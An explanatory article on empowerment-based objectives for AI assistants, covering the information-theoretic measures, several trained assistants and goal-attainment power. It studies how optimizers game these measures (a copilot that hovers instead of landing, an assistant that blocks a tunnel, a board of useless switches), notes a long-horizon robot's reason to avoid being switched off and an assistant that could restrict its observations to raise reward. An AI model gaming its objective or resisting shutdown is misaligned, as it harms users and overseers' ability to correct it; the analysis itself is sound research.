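# Human-empowerment objectives for AI assistants and how optimizers can game them

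## What it means to maximize a person's empowerment

An AI assistant is a computer system that acts on someone's behalf, for example by booking their meetings or clearing boxes out of their way. Its principal is the person or group that it should serve and that should be able to correct it. Most designs for assistants start from what the principal wants, which the designers write down as a goal or the system works out from instructions and behaviour. A smaller line of research designs assistants to leave the principal with as much power as possible to bring about whatever they might want, now or later, without guessing what that is.

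To maximize power, a machine needs a numerical measure of it. This research began with the measure in Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* (2005), which is about how sensors and limbs might evolve and does not discuss assistants. The measure uses two ideas from information theory, mutual information and channel capacity, and a small example can explain both.

### Four buttons and four rooms

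Suppose a hallway panel has four buttons, each of which opens the door to a different room. An observer can see the doors but not the panel. If someone presses the four buttons equally often, the observer starts with four equally likely possibilities, and seeing which door opened leaves only one. Going from four possibilities to one takes two halvings, so the open door carries 2 bits of information about which button was pressed.

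Mutual information extends this to uneven and unreliable cases. It is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Salge, Glackin and Polani, in their survey *Empowerment* (2013), build it up from entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is the average uncertainty about X before anyone looks. With A for the action and S for the later state of the world, the mutual information is

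I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The last term, H(S | A), is the uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known. On the working panel it is zero, because the button determines which room opens, so I(A; S) is the full 2 bits. Suppose instead that the wiring is faulty and every press opens a room at random. All four rooms still open equally often, so H(S) is still 2 bits, but H(S | A) is now also 2 bits and the mutual information is zero. The person can still end up in any of the four rooms but has no control over which one, so counting the reachable rooms would not reveal the loss of control.

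Mutual information also depends on how often the person presses each button. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the greatest mutual information that any pattern of presses could produce. For the working panel, pressing every button equally often is best and gives a capacity of 2 bits. If the panel is rewired so that two of the buttons open the same room, even pressing yields only 1.5 bits, because the shared room comes up half the time. It is better to press each of the two duplicate buttons a sixth of the time and each of the others a third of the time. The three rooms then come up equally often, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and no pattern does better. Salge and colleagues derive the general rule that, in a world without randomness, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states that the available actions can reach. With noise, there is in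 general no such simple formula, and researchers usually use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of the actions until the result stops improving.

### Empowerment and effective empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues define an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel that runs from its next n actions to what its sensors register afterwards:

E = max over p(a) of I(A_t, …, A_{t+n−1}; S_{t+n})

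Empowerment is meant to capture what many particular kinds of advantage have in common. More sugar around a bacterium, higher rank for a chimpanzee and more money in a person's bank account all let the agent do more. Empowerment measures this by the outcomes an agent can reach rather than the actions it can take, because many actions lead to the same outcome. A walker on an open grid who can step in four directions or stand still has 3,125 different sequences of five moves, but these lead to only 61 squares. The walker's five-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, a little under 6 bits.

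The maximum in the formula is taken over all the ways the agent could act, and the pattern of actions that attains it need not resemble anything the agent will ever do. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) accordingly describes empowerment as the options available and visible to an organism. For example, an agent that seeks empowerment might prefer to stand where it could jump off a cliff, even if it never jumps.

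The description says "visible" because S in the original 2005 definition is a sensor reading. Under that definition, a person's ability to make one of their own neurons fire does not count as control if they never perceive the result. Later work mostly replaces sensor readings with states of the world. Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) gives a good reason for the change, which is that an agent that wants its actions to show up in its own sensors can largely succeed by standing in front of a mirror. Below, empowerment means the channel capacity from a person's actions to later states of the world.

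Taking the maximum causes a separate problem when the agent is a real person. Cannell points out that anyone could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing certain strings of characters that are not especially long. Capacity includes those strings among everyone's options, even though they aren't options in practice because nobody can find them.

Assistant designers often use a different quantity, which Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) call effective empowerment in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. It is the same mutual information between a person's actions and the state some steps later, but it is calculated from how the person and the assistant actually behave instead of being maximized over all the ways the person could choose actions. Suppose the person at the four-button panel presses one button 90% of the time and splits the remaining 10% equally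 among the other three. The capacity is still 2 bits, but the effective empowerment is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 30, or about 0.63 bits.

| Panel | How the person presses | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, four rooms | All equally often | 2 | 2 |
| Four buttons, four rooms | One 90% of the time, the rest equally | 2 | 0.63 |
| Four buttons, four rooms | Always the same one | 2 | 0 |
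| Two buttons share a room | All equally often | 1.58 | 1.5 |
| Every press opens a random room | Any pattern | 0 | 0 |

Writers easily confuse these two quantities. Effective empowerment depends on both what the world allows and what the person habitually does. By Yang and colleagues' formula, a key that its owner is certain never to use adds nothing to effective empowerment, just as the person who always presses the same button scores zero even when the panel works perfectly. Yet they illustrate effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key, and give the key-holder the higher value even if that agent chooses to stay put, which is true of capacity. An assistant that computes effective empowerment also needs a human model, meaning a model of how the person acts, including their mistakes and false beliefs.

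### From the agent to the person it serves

For about a decade, most work on empowerment had artificial agents maximize their own. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that a robot should also maximize someone else's. They started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot may not injure a human or through inaction let one come to harm, must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Salge and Polani accept the intent of the laws but object to their being written in English. Courts argue over what counts as harm, and a robot whose sensors and body differ radically from a human's would find it even harder to tell. Empowerment would avoid this problem of interpretation because the robot can calculate it from a model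 of what actions lead to.

Salge and Polani replace each law with a different channel capacity. For the third law, the robot maximizes the capacity from its own actions to its own sensors, which falls to zero if it breaks down. For the first, it maximizes the capacity from the human's actions to the human's sensors, which falls to zero if the human dies and shrinks if anything restricts what the human can do. For the second, obedience, it maximizes the capacity from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, which they call transfer empowerment. This capacity is large when the robot stays where the human can affect it and responds predictably, so that the human could learn to steer it with gestures.

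One of Salge and Polani's simulations shows how this can produce help that nobody asked for. A laser beam bars a person's way, and the robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. Salge and Polani computed the person's empowerment for each possible position of the robot. It was highest when the robot stood in the beam, because the person could then walk past. It was low when the robot was right beside the person and in the way, and it was constant once the robot was too far away to affect it. A robot that moves toward higher values ends up standing in the beam, although the calculation contains no information about whether the person wants to cross.

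Salge and Polani present the three quantities as secondary to whatever job the robot has, and they do not claim to give a complete account of ethical behaviour. They also identify the time horizon, the number of steps over which the calculation looks ahead, as a critical limitation. A robot with a short horizon could protect someone from a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would count a restriction that prevents damage years later, such as an environmental law, as pure loss. They conjecture, but have not shown, that a long enough horizon would make two of the three quantities unnecessary, because a robot that looked far ahead would keep itself in working order and responsive to preserve the human's future options. That reason to keep itself running would also give the robot some reason to avoid being switched off.

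### Helping without knowing the goal

Salge and Polani offer a heuristic for robots that share a room with people. Cannell makes a much larger claim about AI systems more capable than any human, arguing that safe AI "simply needs to empower us." The argument rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue much the same intermediate ones. Whatever people want to achieve in fifty years, they will probably do better if they stay alive and have more knowledge, health, money and influence. If nearly every long-term plan begins with gathering power, an assistant can carry out the first part of the plan without knowing the person's final goal.

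Cannell also considers how hard such an AI would be to build, and holds that at least one of four statements must be true: instrumental convergence fails in realistic environments; an approximate drive for empowerment is of no use to a general AI; such an AI will not learn models of itself and others; or the difference between a selfish AI and an altruistic one is whose empowerment it maximizes. Cannell finds the first three implausible and accepts the fourth. A selfish AI would predict possible futures, find itself in them, estimate its own power there and choose accordingly. An altruistic AI would do the same but estimate someone else's power. Most technical objections to the altruistic AI, such as the amount of computation needed to measure empowerment or the errors in any approximation, therefore apply equally to the selfish one. Cannell concludes that these objections are no reason to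 think the altruistic AI is harder to build than the dangerous, selfish one.

Maximizing empowerment differs from the better-known approach of assistance games, in which the AI is uncertain about the person's utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and learns about it from their actions. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that assistance games require a true utility function that exists and can be identified, whereas an assistant that maximizes the person's power doesn't need any belief about their actual goal.

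Convergence applies to the means, though, and people gather means in order to use them. If each door in the four-room example locked behind whoever walked through it, a person would have 2 bits of empowerment in the hallway and none once inside the room they wanted. Their empowerment would drop just as they used it to get what they wanted. Salge and colleagues noted in 2013 that an algorithm that maximizes empowerment will not seek out the state somebody wants if that state is not itself rich in options. A commenter on Cannell's essay made the point in terms of money, predicting that an empowering AI would favour its user accumulating resources and never spending them. Cannell agreed that a long horizon favours saving. The suggested remedies were to discount the future at about the rate that humans do, and to use learned human values for the short term. The second remedy, which is presumably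 why the essay's title includes the word "almost", again requires finding out what people want, a task the proposal had seemed to make unnecessary.

The case for empowerment as an objective is still reasonable over a middle range. An assistant that opens doors, clears obstructions and keeps its user alive will be useful to people with many different aims, and researchers have since trained assistants on approximations of the measure. How far the case extends depends on what happens when a capable system maximizes the measure.

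### Corrigibility, gaming and measures as targets

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let its principal correct it, change it or shut it down, and to help them do so. It seems naturally connected to empowerment, since a person who can switch off a machine has an option they would otherwise lack. In Salge and Polani's simulations, the robot stops whenever the human comes within a fixed distance. Transfer empowerment is slightly higher in a ring at that distance, where a step forward or back decides whether the robot can move. Heitzig and Potham want corrigibility to follow from an objective built on human power rather than be imposed separately. Cannell considers it useful only for an AI that starts out with the wrong objective, and so unnecessary if human empowerment is the right one. But corrigibility is meant to protect against a wrong objective, and designers may not know that they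 have chosen one.

The mistake to worry about here is one that allows gaming, which means raising a measured quantity without raising what its designers wanted it to track. An optimizer can do this without malice or any understanding of the designers' intentions, as long as the measure differs from what it was meant to track and the search is thorough enough.

Empowerment describes people's situations well when nobody is trying to maximize it. It ranks being free above being imprisoned and being healthy above being sick, as nearly everyone would. But an optimizer searches all the arrangements within its reach for the one with the highest empowerment. If an arrangement scores very high but is useless to the person, the optimizer will tend to choose it, even if such arrangements were rare before the search began.

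*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this can happen, using a construction that closely fits the hallway example. Suppose the person might have any of four goals, say to enter one of the four rooms, and the assistant chooses between two settings. In the first, the doors respond to the person. In the second, the doors stay shut and the person gets a board of seven switches unrelated to these goals. The person has three steps, and the measure now counts whole histories instead of only end states, as it did in the earlier examples. When the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or enter none, which makes 13 possible histories and log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. On the board, they can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each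 step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. An assistant that maximizes capacity therefore chooses the second setting, and the person can no longer enter any of the rooms.

They designed this case to make their point, and it does not show how often real assistants would meet one like it. But two things suggest that it matters in practice. First, the board's capacity grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the capacity of the working doors grows only with the logarithm of that number, so a longer horizon widens the gap. Second, the world is full of things that could be controlled but that nobody cares about. People want a clean room and don't care where each speck of dust is, yet control over the specks would count for many bits of empowerment.

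Effective empowerment gives the right answer here. Someone trying to get into a room has no reason to play with the switches, so the board scores zero, while the working doors score 2 bits if the four goals are equally likely. The measure fails in other cases. If the person who presses one button 90% of the time starts pressing all four equally often, their effective empowerment rises from 0.63 to 2 bits, although every door works exactly as before. If someone rewires the panel overnight so that each button opens a room other than the one on its label, a person who keeps following the labels ends up in the wrong room, but neither measure changes because the link between button and room is as reliable as ever. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work through a two-goal version in which one interface delivers the intended outcome 90% of the time and the swapped one never does. With either interface,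 the trajectory carries 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal.

They do not claim that any of the measures they study is, by itself, a safe objective for an AI system. For systems already in use, they propose a statistic that engineers could compute from interaction logs to check how much power users still have. They advise against training on it because, they write, rewarding a system on its own measurement "corrupts the measurement."

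## Assistants trained to increase human empowerment

Between 2020 and 2025, researchers built four assistants that learn to increase a person's empowerment. They work in small simulated worlds, a video game, a simulated kitchen and a code editor. None of them computes channel capacity exactly, because the number of action sequences grows too fast with their length. A walker with five moves has nearly ten million sequences of ten. Each assistant instead uses a substitute that takes less computation, and much of what it learns to do, including its mistakes, comes from that substitute.

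### Clearing paths and steadying a lander

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested an assistant of this kind with real people, which by their account nobody had done before. AvE stands for Assistance via Empowerment. The assistant learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts toward those that earn more reward. Its reward has two parts:

R = R_original + c × (estimated human empowerment)

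The first part covers whatever does not depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The coefficient c sets the weight of the empowerment estimate.

On a small grid, the program makes that estimate by simulating 1,000 random trajectories from the current position, counting the distinct arrangements of person and objects at the end, and taking the logarithm of the count. Counting fails in a continuous world, where almost no two end states are identical, so there the program uses the variance of the simulated end states, and a wider spread scores higher. Du and colleagues checked this proxy on a pendulum, where researchers already knew how empowerment varies, and it peaked, as it should, with the pendulum upright. The proxy assumes that noise is weak and about equal everywhere. When that assumption fails, a high score can reflect randomness rather than control, much as a count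 of reachable rooms does not distinguish the faultily wired button panel from the working one.

The grid test used a simulated person who walks straight toward a goal but cannot move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant can move the blocks but does not know the goal. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with one that infers the goal by keeping a list of candidates and updating their probabilities after each of the person's moves. They ran 100 trials with random goals for each starting position. The mean step counts exclude failed trials.

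| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner: success (mean steps) | Person trapped in the centre: success (mean steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment, by counting | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
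| Empowerment, by variance | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

An assistant that increases empowerment is slower than one with a good guess about the person's goal, but much more reliable than one with a bad guess. Goal inference scores low partly because of how the simulated person behaves, though. It fails when the assistant puts a block on top of the true goal, because the person then stands next to the block forever and gives the assistant no further evidence. A real person would probably complain or try to walk around it.

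Du and colleagues ran their test with real people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find the game very difficult. A copilot program shares the controls. It receives the lander's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. It replaces the player's command only if it rates that command worse than the best one by more than a set margin.

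Du and colleagues compared a copilot rewarded only for landing in the right place with one that also earned a small empowerment bonus, so the experiment did not test empowerment alone. The bonus was based on how widely the lander's final positions varied over 10 random trajectories. Because the player and copilot steer the same craft, the bonus reflects how controllable the lander is for the two of them together, without distinguishing the player's control from the copilot's.

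The bonus helped most of the simulated pilots. One who pressed the wrong control 30% of the time landed 11.6% of attempts alone, 8.5% with the plain copilot and 30.7% with the bonus. Only a pilot who tended to repeat the previous action did slightly worse with the bonus, landing 37.3% of attempts rather than 38.4%. Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed 17% of the time with the plain copilot and 33% with the bonus.

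The players' own sense of control improved less clearly. They rated it 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but the difference was no longer significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they asked. Comments from the players suggest that their sense of control didn't improve more clearly because the copilot kept the lander steady partly by reducing their control over the sideways thrusters.

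When c was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, so the lander never came down. Hovering scores higher on the measure than landing because a lander in the air can still drift to many different places, while one on the ground stays put.

### Counting the places a leader can reach

The copilot earned most of its reward from successful landings. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021) asked whether an assistant could learn to help another agent without any reward for that agent's success. They call the agent being helped the leader, and in their experiments it is also a program. The assistant is rewarded for how much choice the leader has. In the simplest version, this is the number of states the leader could reach within a fixed number of steps, which measures channel capacity when nothing is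 random.

In a small grid with a door, the assistant learned to open the door for the leader. An open door lets the leader reach more squares, so the assistant earns the reward wherever the leader is heading.

Another grid had a reward for the leader at the end of a narrow tunnel. Whether the assistant helped or obstructed the leader depended on the horizon, the number of steps over which the assistant counts the squares the leader can reach. With a horizon of three steps, a leader who can also stand still can reach 25 squares in the open, but only 7 in the middle of a long tunnel one square wide and 4 at its closed end. If the assistant has a high discount factor, meaning it values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones, it will therefore expect many steps of low scores once the leader enters the tunnel. It can prevent this by standing in the entrance, which removes only the few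 tunnel squares within three steps of the leader. Franzmeyer and colleagues observed this behaviour when they combined a short horizon with a high discount factor.

With a long enough horizon, the assistant moved aside, because a leader inside the tunnel could walk back out within the horizon and reach most of the grid. Entering the tunnel therefore ruled out few positions, while a blocked entrance put the whole tunnel out of reach. But a longer horizon did not work for every version of the measure. Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran the method of Du and colleagues on this task, and the assistant blocked the leader at horizons of both 3 and 12 steps. A longer horizon also cannot help when the choice is permanent, because the leader has no way back out.

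They also tried a foraging task and a game of tag, in which adversaries chase the leader and the assistants can protect it. In tag, assistants that maximized the leader's choice did better than assistants that learned directly from the leader's success. A plausible explanation, from Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, is that choice gives a denser training signal. The leader's room to move changes at every step, while the leader is caught only occasionally. Cannell treats these results as early evidence for empowerment and calls scaling the method up to realistic simulations an obvious way forward. The tunnel result is a reason for caution about that plan. With the wrong horizon, the assistant kept the leader from its goal to preserve the leader's options, and the assistant's reward did not account for that harm.

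### Learning how much a person's actions matter

Random trajectories show what someone could reach by acting at random. They reveal little about what a particular person can achieve while pursuing a goal, and they become less useful as the world gets more complicated. Heitzig and Potham similarly object that channel capacity does not account for people's limited rationality. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead trained an assistant on effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual actions carry about later states. Researchers studying artificial agents that teach themselves skills draw the same distinction. According to *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), the usual methods in that field maximize effective empowerment, although people often associate them with channel capacity.

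Myers and colleagues call their method Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR. With A for the person's action, S for the current state and S⁺ for a later one, the assistant maximizes the expected value of

Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺ | Sₜ)

The number γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead S⁺ lies. The method picks a random later moment, on average about ten steps away when γ is 0.9. γ also discounts the sum, so the person's later influence counts somewhat less than their influence now. The sum gives the assistant a reason to prepare, for example by using several moves to clear a path. Myers and colleagues also tried a greedy version that counted only the present step, and it did far worse.

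To estimate the mutual information, ESR compares how likely the later state was given the person's action with how likely it was without knowing the action. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, averaged over many occasions, is the mutual information. On the four-button panel, a room is certain to open if its button is pressed, and has a one-in-four chance of opening if the observer knows only that the person presses each button equally often. The ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 2 bits. If the person presses one button 90% of the time, each press of that button yields only 0.15 bits and each press of another button yields 4.9, which averages to the 0.63 bits of the earlier example.

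Nobody has a table of these probabilities for a kitchen or a maze, so ESR learns the ratios by contrastive learning. One neural network turns the current state and both agents' actions into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a later state. Training adjusts them so that a situation gets a high matching score with the future that followed it and a low score with futures from other occasions. A third network learns the same task without the person's action as input. The assistant's reward is the score with the action minus the score without it, which approximates the logarithm of the ratio, up to a constant. The program cycles through gathering experience, updating the networks and updating the assistant.

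Myers and colleagues also prove a link between this objective and what the person gets out of it:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is the effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is the constant 2.718. The person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value, so a higher β means they pick better actions more reliably. The formula implies that the person's average reward is at least (e/β)√E.

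The result depends on strong assumptions, including a very long horizon. Given unlimited time, the person must be able to reach any state. The proof also relies on the starting point eventually ceasing to matter, so it does not cover irreversible losses. The person's possible goals must be spread evenly over all states of the world, which real people's goals are not. Myers and colleagues say that other distributions of goals would need a correction that gives more weight to states that matter more often, which would again require some knowledge of what people want.

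Even where the assumptions hold, J is an average over all the goals a person might have, and it doesn't measure how the person fares on the one they do have. The floor also doesn't rank assistants, so one with higher effective empowerment can still leave the person with less reward than another. The proof also shows that as the horizon grows, no single action has much effect on where the person ends up, and an action is informative about the distant future mainly because it reveals what the person is trying to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues classify objectives of this kind partly by which two variables the information connects. In this limit, an objective defined by the information between actions and states comes to depend on goals.

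The experiments began with harder versions of the block-moving grid. With two blocks, ESR and AvE eventually performed about equally well, although ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, ESR earned much more reward than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program that imitates how people play took the human's part. One of the baselines, reward inference, uses the person's behaviour to try to work out what they want.

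| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR has the highest score in every kitchen, beating random movement by between 21% and 40% (last column). But its rivals were weak, since random movement did about as well as reward inference in two kitchens and far better in the third. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to let its partner choose which dish got made. It waited until the partner put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full.

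ESR needs to observe the person's actions, and it learns by trial and error alongside that person. Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people. They warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might raise its reward by doing so.

### Finishing what the programmer was going to type

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. It addresses a problem familiar to programmers, in which they accept a long block of suggested code and then have to repair the part where the assistant guessed wrong about what they were building. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the code the programmer would predictably have typed next and to stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

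A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can estimate how probable any continuation is. Empower takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point, and asks a model how probable the next token was, then the next two together, then the next three. It keeps the longest stretch of i tokens for which

−log₂ p(next i tokens | text so far) < η

This is the same as requiring the whole stretch to have a probability above 2^(−η). In the simulated tests η was 0.32, which sets the threshold at about 80%. Suppose the model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 95%, 95% and 60%. The first two together have a probability of 90% and all three have 54%, so the assistant learns to suggest only the first two.

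Ellis and colleagues took 4,138 programming-contest problems with one attempted solution each, chose stretches of the solutions by this rule, and fine-tuned the assistant to reproduce them. The method needs no human ratings or test results. Another language model wrote the "human" programs, and the researchers did not check that they were correct. The model that estimated the probabilities was given only the code so far, without the problem the code was meant to solve.

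The information that a person's next token carries about the future text cannot exceed the uncertainty about that token, so someone typing predictable code exercises little effective empowerment. If the assistant takes over those stretches, the person sooner reaches the places where their choices make a difference. This limit justifies skipping predictable text, but it gives less support to the idea that unpredictable text is where the important decisions are, since the wording of a comment can be very hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does.

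Ellis and colleagues tested three assistants with two simulated programmers on 554 contest problems. In each simulation, a large language model acted as the programmer and could accept or reject each suggestion before writing up to ten tokens of its own. The baselines were the same assistants without fine-tuning, sometimes with a cap on suggestion length, and assistants fine-tuned on stretches of fixed or random length.

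| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Problems solved with Empower | Problems solved with the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

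Empower performed better in all six pairings, although the gap in the fifth row is about the size of the measurement error. Its gains over assistants fine-tuned on the next 20 tokens range from 31% to 191% and average about 107%. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, which overstates the typical result.

Acceptance rate was a poor measure of usefulness. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, assistants capped at ten tokens had more of their suggestions accepted than Empower did but solved fewer problems. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a score that counts only correct programs and deducts points for every token the programmer has to read or write. Empower also scored highest on this measure. More importantly, none of the baselines is the simulated programmer working alone, so the results show only that Empower is better than the other assistants,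 not that it is better than no assistant.

In the user study, 18 people each spent 25 minutes on a Python problem without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, capped at 20 tokens per suggestion. When asked which they would enjoy using more, 78% chose Empower. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it. Empower's suggestions seemed more relevant to 61% of participants, but this was not significantly different from half.

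For this study Ellis and colleagues raised η to 4, because people in a pilot tended to prefer that setting. This lowers the minimum probability for a stretch of text from 80% to 6.25%, so the assistant learned from stretches to which the estimating model assigned a fairly low probability as a whole. A stretch of 20 tokens passes if each token has a probability of a little over 87%. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were roughly half as long. People may simply like an assistant that interrupts less. The study did not test this by including an untrained assistant with equally short and infrequent suggestions.

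Enjoyment is also an uncertain sign of empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use language models, found that ordinary conversations with assistants have a meaningful potential to disempower users. It warns that systems optimized for short-term satisfaction may undermine empowerment in the long run, and calls for assistants that support empowerment. Ellis and colleagues hope to extend their method to writing and to agents that automate a person's predictable actions. In those settings, a predictable action may reflect a considered preference or just a habit, and the threshold rule does not distinguish between them.

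### How hard these systems optimized

Together, the experiments are fair evidence that rough substitutes for empowerment can produce useful help. Assistants with no information about the goal cleared paths, opened doors, and helped people land a spacecraft about twice as often. The experiments are much weaker evidence about what happens when a system maximizes the measure as hard as it can, because the researchers kept optimization pressure low, usually for good practical reasons.

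Du and colleagues tried values of c from 0.00001 to 10 and kept 0.001, which gave the most successful landings. Ellis and colleagues chose η for their user study by asking people what they preferred. Both choices relied on people who could tell whether the assistant was helping. This is sensible, but if nobody had written down the goals an assistant was working on, there would be no success rate to tune against.

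Empower hardly optimizes the measure, because it imitates existing text that a fixed rule has selected and never searches for suggestions that would score higher. ESR and the assistants of Franzmeyer and colleagues do search, but in small worlds with simulated partners. A program that walks greedily toward a square has no beliefs or ambitions, so the assistant could not have raised its own score by misleading the program or changing its ambitions. The tests also measured benefits only to the person or program being helped, and Yang and colleagues later found that such an assistant can take power away from a bystander.

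In both the lander and the tunnel, the assistant still got in the way under some settings. A simple learning program with ordinary parameters was enough to cause this. Myers and colleagues describe a similar conflict between goals and options. Having a child limits where parents can go on holiday, but people don't want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason.

None of the four systems has been properly tested for loopholes. Such a test would need a capable optimizer and an environment that contains loopholes, such as a board of useless switches or a partner who can be persuaded. Researchers would also need to record separately whether the person got what they wanted, and keep that record out of both the reward and the tuning.

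## Measuring power as the ability to reach many possible goals

A board of useless switches scores well on channel capacity because capacity doesn't depend on goals. An assistant could instead list things a person might want and work out how likely the person would be to get each one if they tried. Heitzig and Potham built a measure of this kind in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and extended it in 2026, adding axioms to justify most parts of the formula. This measure, goal-attainment power, covers possible goals, so the assistant still doesn't need to guess which of them the person holds.

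### From one goal to a number of bits

A goal here is a set of states of the world. "Be in the kitchen" is the set of all states in which the person is in the kitchen. For each goal g, the human model predicts how the person would act if they were pursuing g. The assistant uses this to calculate their capability C from the current state s:

C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g

C(s, g) = γ × the expected value of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′, if it does not

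C is zero if events end without the person reaching the goal. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the probability that the person reaches the goal, multiplied by γ for each step taken. If someone reaches a room in three steps on 80% of attempts and γ is 0.9, then C is 0.8 × 0.9³, or about 0.58. The prediction also includes the assistant's own behaviour, so an assistant that plans to bar the door lowers the person's capability.

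The person's power in state s combines these numbers over all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1 and rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between k goals and is certain to get the chosen one immediately has log₂ k bits of power. This equals channel capacity on the working four-button panel, but the two measures differ on other panels. The values below use ζ = 2, no discounting, and the four rooms as the only goals.

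| Panel | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) | Goal-attainment power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, and the person wants each room equally often | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Works, and the person wants the same room 90% of the time | 2 | 0.63 | 2 |
| Every press opens a random room | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Every button opens a room other than the one on its label | 2 | 2 | −∞ |

Habits make no difference to goal-attainment power, because C describes what would happen if the person wanted each room in turn. On the mislabelled panel, someone who follows the labels never gets the room they want, so the sum is zero and its logarithm is negative infinity. The board of useless switches gets the same score. Goal-attainment power therefore correctly scores both cases that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed as counterexamples to the information measures. Heitzig and Potham avoid infinite values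 by requiring every state to satisfy at least one goal, which also keeps power from falling below zero. Their simplest examples omit this requirement, as does the table.

### How much the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham start from six axioms for the capability C. Among other things, C must depend only on how probable each course of events is, must be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and must be determined by the distribution of its values one step later. By the theorem that underlies expected utility, these axioms imply that C is based on an expected value, but they don't determine how to transform the numbers before and after averaging. They choose the simplest transformation, multiplication by γ, and call this a pragmatic choice. The discounted probability therefore satisfies the axioms, but other formulas would too.

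The logarithm of a sum of powers has firmer support. Seven further axioms lead to it, and they do so in stages.

| Requirement | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|
| Relabelling goals changes nothing; more capability means more power; goals that are equally attainable in two situations do not affect which ranks higher; adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | Power depends on a sum with one term per goal |
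| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | Each term curves upward as capability grows |
| Delaying every goal equally never changes which of two situations ranks higher | Each term is proportional to C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power over two unrelated matters adds up | Power is the logarithm of the sum |

An example confirms the last requirement. A person who can choose among four rooms and, separately, eight radio stations has 4 × 8 = 32 combinations, and the base-2 logarithm turns that product into a sum, 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

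The second row contains a value judgement. Heitzig and Potham motivate it by comparing a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can only choose between two coin tosses. The sum is 2 for the first person and 4 × (1/2)^ζ for the second. These are equal when ζ is 1, but when ζ is 2 the second person's sum is only 1. It seems right that the first person has more power.

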